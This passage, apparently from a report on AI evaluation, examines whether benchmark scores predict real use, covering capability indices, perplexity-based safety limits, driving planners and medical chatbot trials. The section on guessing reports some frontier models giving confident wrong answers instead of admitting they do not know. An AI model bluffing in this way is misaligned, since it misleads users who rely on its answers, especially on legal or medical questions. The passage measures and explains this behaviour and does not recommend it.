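The two results are compatible, although Zhu presents them as a disagreement between two tests of construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of an ability. A second factor can be too small to stand out in a sample of 96 and still improve predictions slightly. The improvement also depends on the method, because the single average did better with predictors based on decision trees. Since the other three economic benchmarks were always among the 11, the test can't show how well academic scores alone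 would predict economic ones. For most purposes, the more important finding is how well the simple average did.

Earlier researchers cited by Zhu found between one and eight main factors. The number depends heavily on the rule for deciding which factors are large enough to keep, as well as on the models and tests, so it should not be read as a count of language models' abilities.

### Demand levels

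All these methods estimate ability from how a collection of models performed. The General Scales approach of Lexin Zhou and colleagues, also known as ADeLe, starts from the questions instead. A language model uses written criteria to rate each question's demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of particular subjects. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

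Suppose a model correctly answers 90 per cent of questions that need level 2 reasoning, 50 per cent at level 3 and 10 per cent at level 4. Its reasoning ability is then 3. It will probably answer a new question that needs level 4 reasoning incorrectly, even if the question needs very little knowledge and the model has an excellent average on other benchmarks. The one-factor model could predict this only after other AI models had tried similar questions.

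The ADeLe Team objects that an overall score assumes people will use a model under the same conditions as in the test. This is a serious problem for general-purpose models because people use them for many different things. With demand levels, a company can rate a sample of its own questions and compare the ratings with a model's abilities. Adding a hundred weaker models to the comparison also leaves those abilities unchanged. But the method depends on its criteria. If an odd format that no scale covers makes a question hard for a model, the prediction will be too optimistic.

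### Objections to a general factor

A factor describes how models differ from one another and need not correspond to any mechanism inside a single model. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, made this point about Spearman's g in 1916. Suppose there are many small, independent skills of equal importance, and each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses a fraction p₁ of the skills and another uses p₂, they will have about p₁p₂ in common. The correlation between their scores is then

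p₁p₂ / √(p₁ × p₂) = √p₁ × √p₂.

In this model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, as in the one-factor model, although no general ability exists. If each test used 73 per cent of the skills, every correlation would be 0.73.

Epoch AI draws a related distinction for language models. In a "deep" world, performance on seemingly unrelated tasks depends on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, developers have to work on each ability separately, but they work on many at once because their customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The Claude pattern is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

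The distinction between the deep and contingent worlds matters most for tasks that no developer has trained for. A high index is a good reason to expect success on these tasks in the deep world, but a much weaker one in the contingent world. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results match what the index predicts. This is difficult because outsiders do not know what was in the training data, so they cannot tell what is unusual for a model.

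The index doesn't need a mechanism to make good predictions about models trained in much the same way as those in the sample. This is less true for a model with an unusual purpose. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index despite being very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

The general factor may measure real ability even though it tracks model size and release date, because a larger model may have more general ability as a result of its size. Controlling for size could then remove some of that ability from the measure, just as subtracting the effect of practice would remove much of a pianist's skill. Zhu accepts that the part of the factor that follows release date includes real progress. But newer models usually have better data and training as well as more weights, so a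 developer cannot tell from the correlation which of these to invest in.

Training for particular tests is a greater threat. If developers raise a model's scores on several popular benchmarks without improving anything else, its index will be too high. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far those models trail the best closed ones. Such training can also weaken the factor. Among the models that Shibaev and colleagues tested, extra training on software repairs raised scores on SWE-bench Verified, while most scores on other coding tasks fell.

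Even a reliable index has debatable units. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that these intervals depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. Stretching the top of the scale and changing the curves to match would leave every predicted score the same. It is therefore easier to use an index to show that one model is better than another than to show that progress has sped up. Ho and colleagues propose using their index to detect sudden accelerations, but any such finding would depend partly on the choice of scale.

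### Guessing

Models near the top of a general index can differ widely in ways that matter to users. Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. The company published the rates below in October and November 2026, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*.

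| Model | Share of unknown answers that it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on the company's general index in October, and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in November. If two models each failed to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, a user would get 236 wrong answers at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate and 16 at Gemini 4 Argon's. The models ran at different effort settings, which may account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

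A benchmark that deducts marks for wrong answers would not necessarily reveal a model's tendency to guess. Zhu's 12 benchmarks included one such score, and it still correlated positively with all the others, probably because it also rewards knowledge. The tendency to guess depends partly on how answers are rewarded in training. If a model earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, it never loses by guessing. If it also loses 1 point for a wrong answer, a model that is right with probability p gains p − (1 − p) points on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is above one half. Two equally knowledgeable models trained under these two rules would behave very differently. Benchmark averages can hide both guessing rates and retrieval ability, so someone choosing a model for legal or medical questions should check guessing rates separately, and someone who needs answers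 about documents should test retrieval.

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers compare their models using perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, and adopt common safety limits based on perplexity and other measurements. A developer would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

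According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

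Perplexity has advantages over a collection of benchmarks because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions and can keep falling after models have mastered most tests. Predicting text well also draws on many skills at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it a good candidate for one of the measures outsiders need to track progress.

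Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent tool for research, such as forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers measure loss before reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Loss therefore doesn't measure what models learn at that later stage, and Kaplan considers this a drawback in a measure meant to set limits.

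In his figures, GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, so perplexity would not have shown the improvement that other measures found. Anthropic's internal capability index gives GPT-4o 127 and o1 142.5. Ho and colleagues also found a large gap, with capabilities of 1.77 for GPT-4o and 2.28 for o1 at high effort. Their formula multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × the difference in capability), which implies that o1 can complete tasks between six and seven times as long as GPT-4o can.

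In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how common such improvements are. He compared open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity but different release dates, using the Epoch index to measure their capability. At a fixed perplexity, the index rose 52 per cent as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of other training data. He is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

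Losses are also hard to compare between developers, because each one measures loss on its own code. Repetitive code is easier to predict, so a model at OpenAI and a model at Anthropic could both have a loss of 0.8 and still differ greatly in ability. The companies could measure loss on one shared text, but they would have to keep it out of everyone's training data and either split it into tokens the same way or adjust for the difference.

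Perplexity was a better guide to general ability when most progress came from pretraining. A limit on how far developers could lower it would also give them a strong reason to spend more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". If Ivanov's estimate applies to the leading models, such a limit could slow progress by about half at most, and by less if developers moved computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

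## Component scores and whole-system results in driving and medical advice

An index built from many benchmarks still measures a model working alone. People use models as parts of larger systems, in which a car carries out the model's decisions or a patient chooses what to tell it. Researchers have tested the same models alone and inside such systems in self-driving and medical advice. In both fields, some models with excellent scores alone did badly in the larger system.

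### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A planner is the part of a self-driving system that decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. An open-loop test gives the planner sensor data from one moment in a recording of a human driver and measures how far its planned path is from the one the human took. The recording then continues unchanged, whatever path the planner chose. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the car, usually in a simulator, so its errors affect the sensor data it receives next.

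This feedback can turn a small error into a crash. Suppose a planner's inaccuracy moves the car e centimetres to the left every half-second, and let xₜ be the car's distance from the proper path at step t. Then

xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ + e,

where a describes how the planner reacts to being off course. If a is 0.5, the planner removes half of any deviation at each step. If a is 1.2, its reactions make the deviation a fifth larger. When e is 2, a car with the lower value never gets more than 4 centimetres from the path, while a car with the higher value is 3.7 metres away after 20 steps, or ten seconds. An open-loop test would measure the same error of 2 centimetres for both, because it starts every prediction from the human's position, where x is zero. A planner that learned only from good human driving can easily have a high a, since its training data contain few examples of a car in the wrong place.

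### Steering error and completed trips

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well offline tests agree with driving tests. They trained 45 networks to steer from camera images by imitating an automated expert in CARLA, a driving simulator. The offline score was the average squared difference between the network's steering angle and the expert's. The driving score was the share of 25 trips that the network completed in a town and weather it had not seen in training.

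Among the half of the results with the lowest steering error, the correlation between error and success was only 0.39 in absolute value. It was weak partly because a success rate of 40 per cent measured over 25 trips has a standard error of about 10 points, and partly because leaving out the worst half narrows the range of scores. But developers usually choose between fairly good models, and the offline score was little help in telling those apart. When Codevilla and colleagues compared networks that differed in a single setting, such as the amount of training data, the one with the lowest squared error drove best in only 6 of 12 cases.

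Two of the networks had similar average errors, yet one crashed on every trip and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed typically turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, a momentary mistake that barely changes an average over hours of recordings.

Better recordings made the offline test much more informative. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included disturbances to the expert's steering, and to 0.77 with images from two extra cameras, facing 30 degrees to the left and right. A side camera shows roughly what the driver would see if the car were pointing the wrong way, so the test measures whether the network steers back, which is what *a* stands for in the equation above. Replacing squared error with absolute error also raised the correlation, to 0.61 with the original recordings, because absolute error gives less weight to large differences.

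### The planner that won one test and failed the other

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found a negative relationship between open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a simulator and benchmark based on 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how well a planner predicts the human driver's movements over the next 8 seconds. The closed-loop score measures how well the planner drives, including collisions, progress and comfort. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the closed-loop scores below come from simulations in which other traffic reacts to the car.

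| Planner | How it works | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | A small network given only the middle line of its route and its own recent motion | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | A more elaborate network | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | A network given a map-like image, but not its own motion | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | A rule over twenty years old for following the vehicle ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 variants of that rule for 4 seconds and picks the best | 42 | 92 |
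| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, plus a network that adjusts the later part of each plan | 84 | 92 |
| Replay | Repeats the human driver's recorded movements | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open scored best on the open-loop test, although it received no information about other vehicles. When it drove, its errors accumulated in a way the test had missed, and in one example the car gradually left the road. In the same example, IDM stayed safely on the road, but the open-loop test penalised it for choosing a different lane from the human driver.

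The simulator's controller uses only the first 2 seconds of each plan, and PDM-Hybrid changes PDM-Closed's plan only after that point. The two therefore drive the same way, but PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score is twice as high. The replay of the human's movements is perfect by the open-loop standard but scores only 80 in the closed-loop test, because a recording cannot respond when the surrounding cars behave differently.

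PDM-Closed's score of 92 probably overstates how well it would drive a real car. It chooses between paths with a formula much like the benchmark's own, and nuPlan gives every planner the exact positions of other road users. However, the two tests' results conflict even without PDM-Closed, since IDM also did well on one and badly on the other.

### Offline measures that predict driving better

Researchers have since made offline tests more informative by changing what they score and where the planner starts. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, still uses recordings, but it does not reward a planner for resembling the human. A program moves a simulated car along the planned path for 4 seconds and computes

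score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12.

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable surface. The other terms, each between 0 and 1, measure the car's safety margin in time (TTC), progress (EP) and comfort (C). A path that leaves the road scores zero even if it stays close to the human driver's path, while a path in another lane can get the full score.

In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) add starting points away from the human driver's path. Before testing any planner, they use recorded images to generate views from positions up to 2 metres to either side of where the driver was after 4 seconds, and at various distances along the road. The planner plans first from the real recording and then from each generated position. Positions close to where its first plan ended count for more. The final score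 is the first result multiplied by the weighted average of the others, so a planner has to do well both on the driver's path and near it.

"Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving" compared the scores of 83 planners with their results in nuPlan's closed-loop simulation. A planner's distance from the human driver's path had almost no correlation with how well it drove in the simulation. A rule-based score like NAVSIM's, without the extra starting points, accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in closed-loop results, and adding those points raised this to 80 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from scoring a plan's consequences instead of its resemblance to a human's. Many of the 83 planners were variants of a few designs, so the evidence is narrower than that number suggests. The planners also received exact descriptions of the road and traffic, so the comparison did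 not test how well the generated images work for planners that rely on cameras.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for more varied planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, although only eight planners had complete results. For the older measure, distance from the human's path, they report a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners. The figures in their table give −0.14, but seven planners are too few to distinguish either value from zero.

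SafeDrive, the planner with the best record of avoiding collisions, came third of the eight on NAVSIM but fifth in the closed-loop test. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, because Bench2Drive can deduct 30 per cent for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the version of the scoring used in this comparison reports slow driving separately, and SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than two of the planners that moved ahead of it in the closed-loop test. The drop may have been caused by something else that happens over a whole route, such as the build-up of small errors.

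They also cite work at Waymo, the self-driving company, in which open-loop error did predict closed-loop failures as researchers trained one family of models with more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different architectures. Similarly, small token-manipulation tasks predicted perplexity better within a family of designs than between families.

None of these studies tested a planner on a public road. A closed-loop score in a simulator is better evidence about driving than an open-loop score, but it doesn't account for differences between the simulator and real traffic, including how real drivers react.

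### The Oxford trial of medical advice

In medical advice, the connection between the part and the whole is a conversation. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in Britain. They had released it in 2025 under the blunter title *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers.)

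Each participant imagined being the patient in one of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache on a night out. The participant had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and list conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had supplied the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

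When the models answered alone from the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 per cent. The control group did just as well at choosing an action, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. So the models did not help these participants, and may have distracted them from better sources.

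### Where the information was lost

The researchers searched every conversation for the conditions that the models mentioned.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, scores fell by about 26 percentage points because the model never mentioned a relevant condition during the conversation. They fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone and highest in conversation, although the margins of error in conversation overlap.

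To find out why models did worse in conversation, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those 16 participants added symptoms later. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

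Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0 per cent were relevant. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7 per cent were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Part of the loss came from participants listing fewer conditions, because an answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition.

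The standard benchmark did not predict these failures. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is drawn from medical licensing exams. In several cases a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 per cent of its users got that scenario right. Across scenarios and models, the benchmark scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results. This is unsurprising, because an exam question states all the necessary facts clearly and offers a short list of answers, whereas a patient has to work out which facts matter and the model has to ask for any that the patient leaves out.

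The trial has limits. A person who has a terrible headache may describe it better than someone who has only read about one, or may be too frightened to describe it well. The models date from 2024, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, though they would not necessarily do better with users. The result is strong evidence that these three models' high scores did not carry over to advising ordinary people, but much weaker evidence about what a chatbot designed to question patients could do.

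### Simulated patients

Trials with hundreds of people are slow, so developers often have another language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues tested this substitute by repeating their experiment with simulated participants, who read the same scenarios, consulted the same three models and answered the same questions. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times.

The simulated participants did better than people, with 60.7 per cent naming a relevant condition and 57.3 per cent choosing the right action. They were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

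Simulated patients overestimated how well real people would do, and their scores also poorly predicted which scenarios real people would struggle with. For choosing an action, a 10-point rise in the simulated score was associated with a rise of only 2 to 3 points in the human score, depending on the model. For naming conditions, the two scores showed no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they don't support using such simulations to decide whether a chatbot is ready for the public.

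Simulators have worked better for driving than for medical advice because engineers can calculate where a car will be after a given turn of the wheel, but nobody has a comparable model of what a worried person will leave out. A language model that plays the patient with the whole scenario in its prompt tends to describe symptoms clearly and completely, which removes the difficulty the test is meant to measure. A developer could instruct it to be vague or forgetful, but would need to study real conversations to know how vague or forgetful patients are.

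### MAI-DxO and newer models

Newer systems are much better at diagnosis than the models in the Oxford trial. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reported results for MAI-DxO, which uses several AI agents as a panel of doctors. The agents propose diagnoses, choose questions and tests, and challenge one another before settling on an answer.

The test behind these results is closer to a consultation than MedQA is. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary. A separate "gatekeeper" model holds the rest of the case and reveals a finding only in answer to a specific request, so a system that doesn't ask about recent travel or order a blood test has to diagnose without that information.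 The benchmark also adds up the cost of the visits and tests.

MAI-DxO was right in 83 per cent of these cases, and doctors with reference materials were right in 36 per cent. Park (2026), in a Korean news report, gives a figure of 22 per cent for doctors without references. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent. Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report on the same study, points out that specialists or teams normally handle cases as hard as those in the journal, and that neither took part. He adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's panel added a further gain. The results are very good evidence that the system can choose useful questions and interpret the answers, and that it does both better than a generalist working alone on such cases.

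These results are weaker evidence about conversations with patients. The gatekeeper answers requests from a written case in which doctors have already recorded the findings. It doesn't forget a symptom, misunderstand a medical term or ignore the conclusion, as a patient might. Because MAI-DxO asks questions, it might have gathered much of what the Oxford participants left out, but this test doesn't measure how often people would fail to use its correct suggestions when making a decision.

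Another study used actual emergency patients. *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes how researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model at three moments, from a patient's arrival to admission. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) identifies the model as o1-preview. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Real cases are messier than journal cases, so this is stronger evidence about diagnosis in practice. But the hospital had already treated these patients, so the model depended on information hospital staff had gathered.

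Gathering information may still be a particular weakness. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored 27 points higher on average than the strongest medical model, and the experts 37 points higher. The experts also conducted more focused interviews, but the best models matched or beat them on ratings of diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment. These patients were simulated too, so the gap may be larger or smaller with real ones.

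Some evidence from real patients is encouraging. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) describes a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one under the safety criteria set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Zero stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. The study supports the claim that a chatbot can take histories under supervision, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbot does this better than a nurse or a questionnaire. Xi (2026), in a summary for 2 Minute Medicine, reports that patients who used an AI symptom-assessment platform in a study by Cotte and colleagues became less uncertain and used care more appropriately. A platform built for this purpose may guide its users more than the general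 chatbots in the Oxford trial did, so this result and the Oxford one can both be right.

Microsoft presents MAI-DxO as a tool for clinicians, who are better than patients at deciding which findings matter. But clinicians do not always use advice well. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another study, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help, although the AI alone outperformed them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish whether MAI-DxO improves patients' health. Microsoft plans a hospital study at Beth Israel Deaconess. To measure the tool's value there, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors have it with patients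 whose doctors do not, because counting only its correct diagnoses would not show whether doctors acted on them.

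## When a test of a part supports a conclusion about the whole

A model that does well alone can do badly in a larger system because the other parts change the job it has to do. In 1962 the social scientist Herbert Simon described "nearly decomposable" systems, in which the interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. In such a system, the other parts hardly change the job each part has to do.

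His example was an insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Suppose a temperature difference between two cubicles halves every 20 minutes, and one between two rooms halves every two days. After three hours, an 8-degree difference between cubicles has shrunk to less than 0.02 degrees, but a 10-degree difference between rooms is still 9.6 degrees. An engineer can therefore predict a room's temperature over that time very well from a test of that room alone. After two weeks, the rooms differ by less than 0.1 degrees, and each one's temperature depends on all the others. So a test of a part can predict its behavior well in the short run but poorly in the long run.

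Simon thought most complex systems in nature are nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact only weakly, though he conceded that people may fail to notice or understand the systems that aren't. A language model may not be nearly decomposable. Programmers deliberately separate the modules of ordinary software, but a language model's skills share weights, and nothing in its training keeps them apart. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the skills interact, for instance by testing one alone and then in the middle of other work.

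### Assumptions about the surroundings

In assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers who prove software correct write down what each component needs from the rest of the system. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) uses the notation ⟨A⟩M⟨P⟩, which means that any system containing component M has property P if the system satisfies assumption A.

For example, a search routine may be guaranteed to find any number in a list, provided the list is in ascending order. It checks the middle entry and discards the half that cannot contain the number. If it searches for 9 in the list 9, 4, 2, 7, 5, it checks the 2, discards everything to the left and wrongly reports that 9 is missing. This does not violate the guarantee, because the list was out of order.

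To prove that a system of two components has property P, an engineer can prove that the first component guarantees P whenever an assumption A holds, and then prove separately that the second component always makes A true. *A Correct Algorithm for Identifying Independent Variable Sets in Reactive Systems* (2023) gives the ability to analyse components independently as a main advantage of this method. But the rule does not allow circular arguments. Suppose a drafting program writes accurate reports if an editing program gives it good notes, and the editing program gives good notes if the reports are accurate. Both statements can be true even when the reports are inaccurate and the notes are bad.

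A benchmark score depends on assumptions, most of which are left unstated. A model that summarises 95 per cent of test documents correctly may need them to be complete, in English and free of scanning errors, and its developers may not know which of these conditions matter. Wind-tunnel engineers do know what to match, because dynamic similarity specifies which ratios must be the same for the scale model and the full-size object. A test also covers only a sample of environments, unlike a proof, which covers every environment that satisfies its assumptions.

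Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much a missing input can lower accuracy. They split the solution of a mathematics problem into four stages, each a separate call to the same model. Google's Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0 per cent of 200 problems when each later stage saw only the previous stage's output, and 55.5 per cent when every stage could also see the original problem. The model and the instructions for each stage were the same in both cases, so tests of the stages with complete information would not have predicted the lower figure. A single call solved 79.5 per cent, so splitting up the work lowered accuracy even when every stage could see the problem.

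This was the largest loss in their main tests. Pipelines lost an average of 15 points when a stage passed on only a list of quantities and the question, compared with 4 points when it restated the problem in prose. A list containing "12 apples" and "3 apples" is little use if it omits that Ben has 3 fewer than Ann. In a three-stage version, also asking for the relationships between the quantities cut Gemma's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0.

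### Twenty steps at 95 per cent

The scores of the parts do not determine the score of the whole, even if every part works as well in the system as it did alone. Suppose a task has twenty steps, a model gets each step right in 95 per cent of attempts, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. If no errors are corrected, the model's success rate on the whole task could be anywhere from 0 to 95 per cent, depending on how the errors are spread across attempts.

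| How errors occur | Calculation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | 0.95²⁰ | 36% |
| Always together, in the same tasks | 0.95 | 95% |
| Independently, but the system catches and repairs half | 0.975²⁰ | 60% |
| Never together, so every task has exactly one | 1 − 20 × 0.05 | 0% |

The component score is the same in every row, so it cannot be used to tell which row applies. Real cases often fall in between. A model that gets steps right 99 per cent of the time on nine tenths of tasks and 59 per cent of the time on the rest still averages 95 per cent, and it completes 74 per cent of tasks.

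*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how task length affects success when errors are independent. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it has a 50 per cent chance of completing a task of ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is about 14 steps at 95 per cent accuracy per step, 69 at 99 per cent and 693 at 99.9 per cent. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

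But they also found that accuracy does not stay constant. In their experiment, models looked up a number for each word they received and added it to a running total. Most were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best model in one comparison made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. A model's own errors also become part of the record it continues from. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned before answering.

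A step can also be harder in a longer task, even before anything has gone wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same problems at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the first steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on those first steps. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect.

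*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) describes another way this can happen. When a prompt combines several tasks, models shorten their reasoning on all of them by about the same proportion. Suppose one task normally gets 200 tokens of reasoning and needs 80, while another gets 2,000 and needs 1,800. A 30 per cent cut still leaves enough for the first task, at 140 tokens, but leaves the second with 1,400, which is 400 too few.

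Scores on whole tasks do not reveal the pattern of errors either. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure might be roughly constant throughout a task. He later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk probably falls. Zhao shows that scores on tasks of different lengths cannot establish that it does. Suppose an agent's risk of failure is 10 per cent per hour on half of its tasks and 50 per cent on the others. Over all tasks, 30 per cent of runs fail in the first hour, 24 per cent of the remaining runs in the second and 19 per cent in the third. The overall rate falls because a growing share of the remaining runs are on the easier tasks, even though the risk within each task stays constant.

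Repeating the same task can show whether failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that suggests they are: an agent's repeated runs at a METR task all had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model". It describes a simulated vending-machine business that capable models usually ran at a profit but occasionally ruined, with little chance of recovery after things went wrong.

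Repairs are hard to predict from component scores because a system has to notice an error and then correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measured the two steps separately in systems where models review earlier answers. When a model rejected an earlier answer, it failed to produce a correct replacement in 53 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test.

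In the twenty-step task, suppose a checker detects 80 per cent of errors and correctly repairs a fifth of those. It repairs 16 per cent of all errors, which raises the share of tasks the system completes from 36 to 42 per cent. If the checker also introduces errors into 1 per cent of the correct steps, the completion rate falls to 35 per cent, slightly worse than with no checker.

### Reweighting a score

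Sometimes a test contains the same kinds of question as real use, but in different proportions. Suppose model A gets 95 per cent of easy questions right and 40 per cent of hard ones. On a test with 80 per cent easy questions, it scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 = 84 per cent. If only 30 per cent of the questions in real use are easy, its expected score there is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 40 = 56.5 per cent.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Test (80% easy) | Use (30% easy) |
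|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 84% | 56.5% |
| B | 85% | 60% | 80% | 67.5% |

Model A outscores model B on the test but does worse in use, although neither model has changed. If A had been better at both kinds of question, it would have outscored B on any mixture of the two.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study when researchers may carry results from one population to another in this way, which they call transportability. They imagine a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well at a given age in both cities, then

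P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

Here P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome y in Los Angeles when doctors give treatment x to people of age z, and P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers of that age. The sum runs over all ages.

A model's success rate on each kind of question must be the same in the test and in use. The test must also include every kind that occurs in use, and researchers must know how common each kind is there. Sorting questions in the wrong way can easily break these conditions. Suppose researchers cannot judge difficulty directly, so they sort questions by length. If 90 per cent of the short questions in the test are easy but only half of those in use are, model A's success rate on short questions falls from 89.5 per cent in the test to 67.5 per cent in use. Adjusting for the number of short questions would not correct this.

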